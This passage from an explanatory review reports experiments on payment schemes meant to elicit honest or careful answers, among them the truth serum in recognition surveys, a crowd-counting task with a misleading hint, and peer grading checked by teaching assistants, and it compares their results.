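People under the truth serum still recognised nearly as many real items as the comparison group did, so they weren't just denying everything. In the laboratory they spent longer on the survey, 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds, which suggests they took more care. Some false claims were probably honest errors, since even with the truth serum 54 per cent said they recognised "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection".

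These participants may have been responding to the promise that honesty pays rather than to the payments themselves. The online experiment offers some evidence, because after each item participants saw what each answer had earned. Among those also paid to exaggerate, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items.

In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. Participants falsely claimed to recognise 19 per cent of invented items overall. By the last quarter of the survey, their rate was lower than that of both the truth-serum and comparison groups in the online experiment, but only the difference from the comparison group was statistically significant. The researchers had fixed the scores that determined the payments in advance, using the earlier truth-serum group's answers, so participants could learn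 which answers paid but could not have changed the scores by colluding.

When other people exaggerate, the truth serum can reward false claims. In the laboratory experiment, a claim to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average in the group that had only the truth serum. When the researchers calculated scores for the group they had paid only to exaggerate, the same claim scored 0.23 and an honest denial scored 0.08.

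The truth serum also led to fewer false claims than a signed oath. Among 70 people who earned 15 cents for every item they said they recognised, those under the truth serum said they recognised 21 per cent of the invented items, compared with 52 per cent for those who had signed the oath.

In the last experiment, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was real, 44 per cent were in favour, compared with 76 per cent when it was hypothetical. The truth serum brought the hypothetical figure down to 47 per cent.

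Gao and colleagues also cite an anonymous survey that tested the truth serum on more than 2,000 academic psychologists, who said whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. The researchers promised one group that more truthful answers, as measured by the truth serum, would increase a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. They promised the comparison group only that they would make a donation.

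| Practice | Admitted without the truth serum | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 16% | 23% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted | 27% | 35% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The differences were statistically significant for the first two practices, but not for falsifying data or the other seven. The researchers could not check the answers, so they assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. They also could not separate the effect of the incentive from that of the accompanying request for honesty.

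### Counting cameras after a misleading hint

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, chose a more tedious task than recognising a name. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. They told some workers that images like this one contained 60 devices on average, gave others the correct figure of 34, and gave the rest no hint.

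The hint of 60 acts as a cheap shared signal, and a misleading one, like Florida's popularity in the Africa question.

The researchers compared five payment schemes, each designed to pay about five cents per task. Under plain agreement, a worker earned one cent, plus four more if her count was within one of another worker's. The peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on unexpected answers, offered a bonus of one cent for a match near the hinted number and six cents for a match elsewhere. The table shows how far each group's average count was from the correct answer:

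| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Plain agreement | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | Not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum cut the error by about 85 per cent compared with a flat fee. Its advantage over plain agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). When the hint was correct, the peer truth serum offered less for the right answer than for a wrong one, but the error did not differ significantly from that under a flat fee.

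These figures measure accuracy, so they reflect effort only indirectly. One worker's overcount can cancel another's undercount in the average. A lower bonus near 60 also gives workers a reason to avoid that number whether or not they counted carefully. The researchers had supplied the hint themselves, so they knew which answer to pay less for. A requester who does not know what cue her workers share cannot adjust the payment this way.

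Rewarding workers simply for agreeing with each other has worked well where no wrong answer is especially tempting. Faltings and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and Fu in which people counted the nouns in lists of 30 words. A bonus for matching a randomly chosen peer raised accuracy more than comparison with known answers did. In another experiment, workers who classified the content of websites were more accurate when the researchers both offered them money and asked them to think about how their peers would likely respond. Faltings and colleagues point out that the possible answers in these studies were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to fall back on.

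Outside these small tasks, *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online opinion-poll platform. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an outcome. The two methods performed similarly. This suggests that peer prediction can work on a live platform, but not that it does better than a flat fee.

### Peer grading with checks by teaching assistants

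A university course at the University of British Columbia used trusted evaluations instead of relying on agreement alone. In *Mechanical TA* (2015), Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown describe three years of peer grading in a class of about 70 students, who wrote a short essay almost every week. In the later years, three classmates graded each essay, and its mark was the median of their grades. The system combined several kinds of checking:

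- Every student began as a supervised reviewer. A teaching assistant marked all her reviews and also graded the essays she had reviewed.
- A student whose reviews were good enough became independent. She then received full marks for each review unless an assistant checked it.
- Assistants checked the reviews of every essay with a mark above a set threshold, such as 80 per cent, and a random selection of the others. If they found a poor review, they could go back and mark the student's earlier ones.
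- Students could appeal against a grade if they explained in 100 words why it was unfair.

Assistants always checked high marks because a lazy reviewer could otherwise give every essay a high mark. An unchecked review earned full marks in this course, so a check could only lower the student's score for reviewing. In Zarkoob and colleagues' later scheme, an unchecked report earns nothing, so the scheme can check the common grade less often.

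In 2013, the course added practice essays that assistants had already graded, so that students could see at once where their own grades differed. Nearly a third of the class became independent after one assignment, and everyone had by the end of the term. Only one student later lost that status, whereas in 2011, when the standard for promotion was more lenient, assistants had to return many students to supervision. Exam marks were significantly higher in 2013 than in either earlier year. But the course also introduced a more detailed grading guide in 2013, and each year had different students, so the practice essays may not have caused the improvement.

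Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised ones, according to the assistants' marks. This shows that the promotion test identified good reviewers, but the researchers would have needed a similar class without checks to measure whether the threat of checks made them work. The course also shows that such a system is practical, since the researchers say they could not have set weekly essays if assistants had to grade every one.

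Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Mechanical TA 2*, describe a successor to Mechanical TA that estimates how well each student grades and uses the estimates to direct the teaching assistants' checks. They report evidence of its effectiveness from four offerings of a large undergraduate class.

### Why the results differ

Participants in both the candy game and the recognition surveys seem to have learned what paid, which led them away from honesty in the candy game and towards it in the surveys. Under the candy game's first rule, players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than the $0.91 they would have earned if everyone had been honest. In the online recognition survey, people under the truth serum who were also paid to exaggerate earned an average of 35 cents per item, while someone who claimed to recognise everything would have earned 8 cents.

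The studies also differed in how easily people could coordinate and how much work an honest answer took:

| Study | Effort needed for a good answer | What the researchers measured | Opportunity to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy game | None | Honesty | High: same partners, visible claims |
| Recognition surveys | Little | False claims, and time spent in one experiment | Low: people answered separately |
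| Survey of psychologists | Little | Admissions | Low: anonymous, one survey |
| Counting task | Substantial | Accuracy of the average count | Low: separate workers, one image |
| Peer-graded course | Substantial | Quality of reviews and exam marks | Higher: classmates for a whole term |

Faltings and colleagues object that the candy game was very different from normal crowd work because it was played repeatedly and required no significant effort. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest mixing the groups after every round. The objection is weaker for a class whose members grade each other's work all term.

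Workers also need some understanding of the rule. In the counting task, 28.5 per cent of workers under the Bayesian truth serum found the task difficult, compared with 9 per cent under the other schemes, and 78 per cent thought the instructions were clear, compared with 95 per cent under the other schemes. Weaver and Prelec's participants probably found it easier because they only had to predict the share of people who would say yes and were simply told that honest answers would earn more.

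Explaining incentives more fully can make reports less accurate. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a scoring rule designed to make honesty the best strategy even for people who dislike risk. Participants reported a probability that the researchers already knew, so the result did not depend on other people's answers. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40 per cent of their reports were wrong.

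A requester might therefore do better to tell workers only that honest answers earn more, though workers who see their payments can test this claim. An expert who answers "Maine" under plain agreement would soon find that it was false.

Among these experiments, only the counting task deliberately introduced a misleading cue that all the workers shared. None tested what happens when workers find such a cue themselves and the requester does not know about it. The experiments also did not test payment by level, so they do not show whether an expert would report both the popular answer and her own, or whether the extra pay would lead anyone to become better informed. The main experiments date from 2015 or earlier, before workers could copy answers from chatbots.
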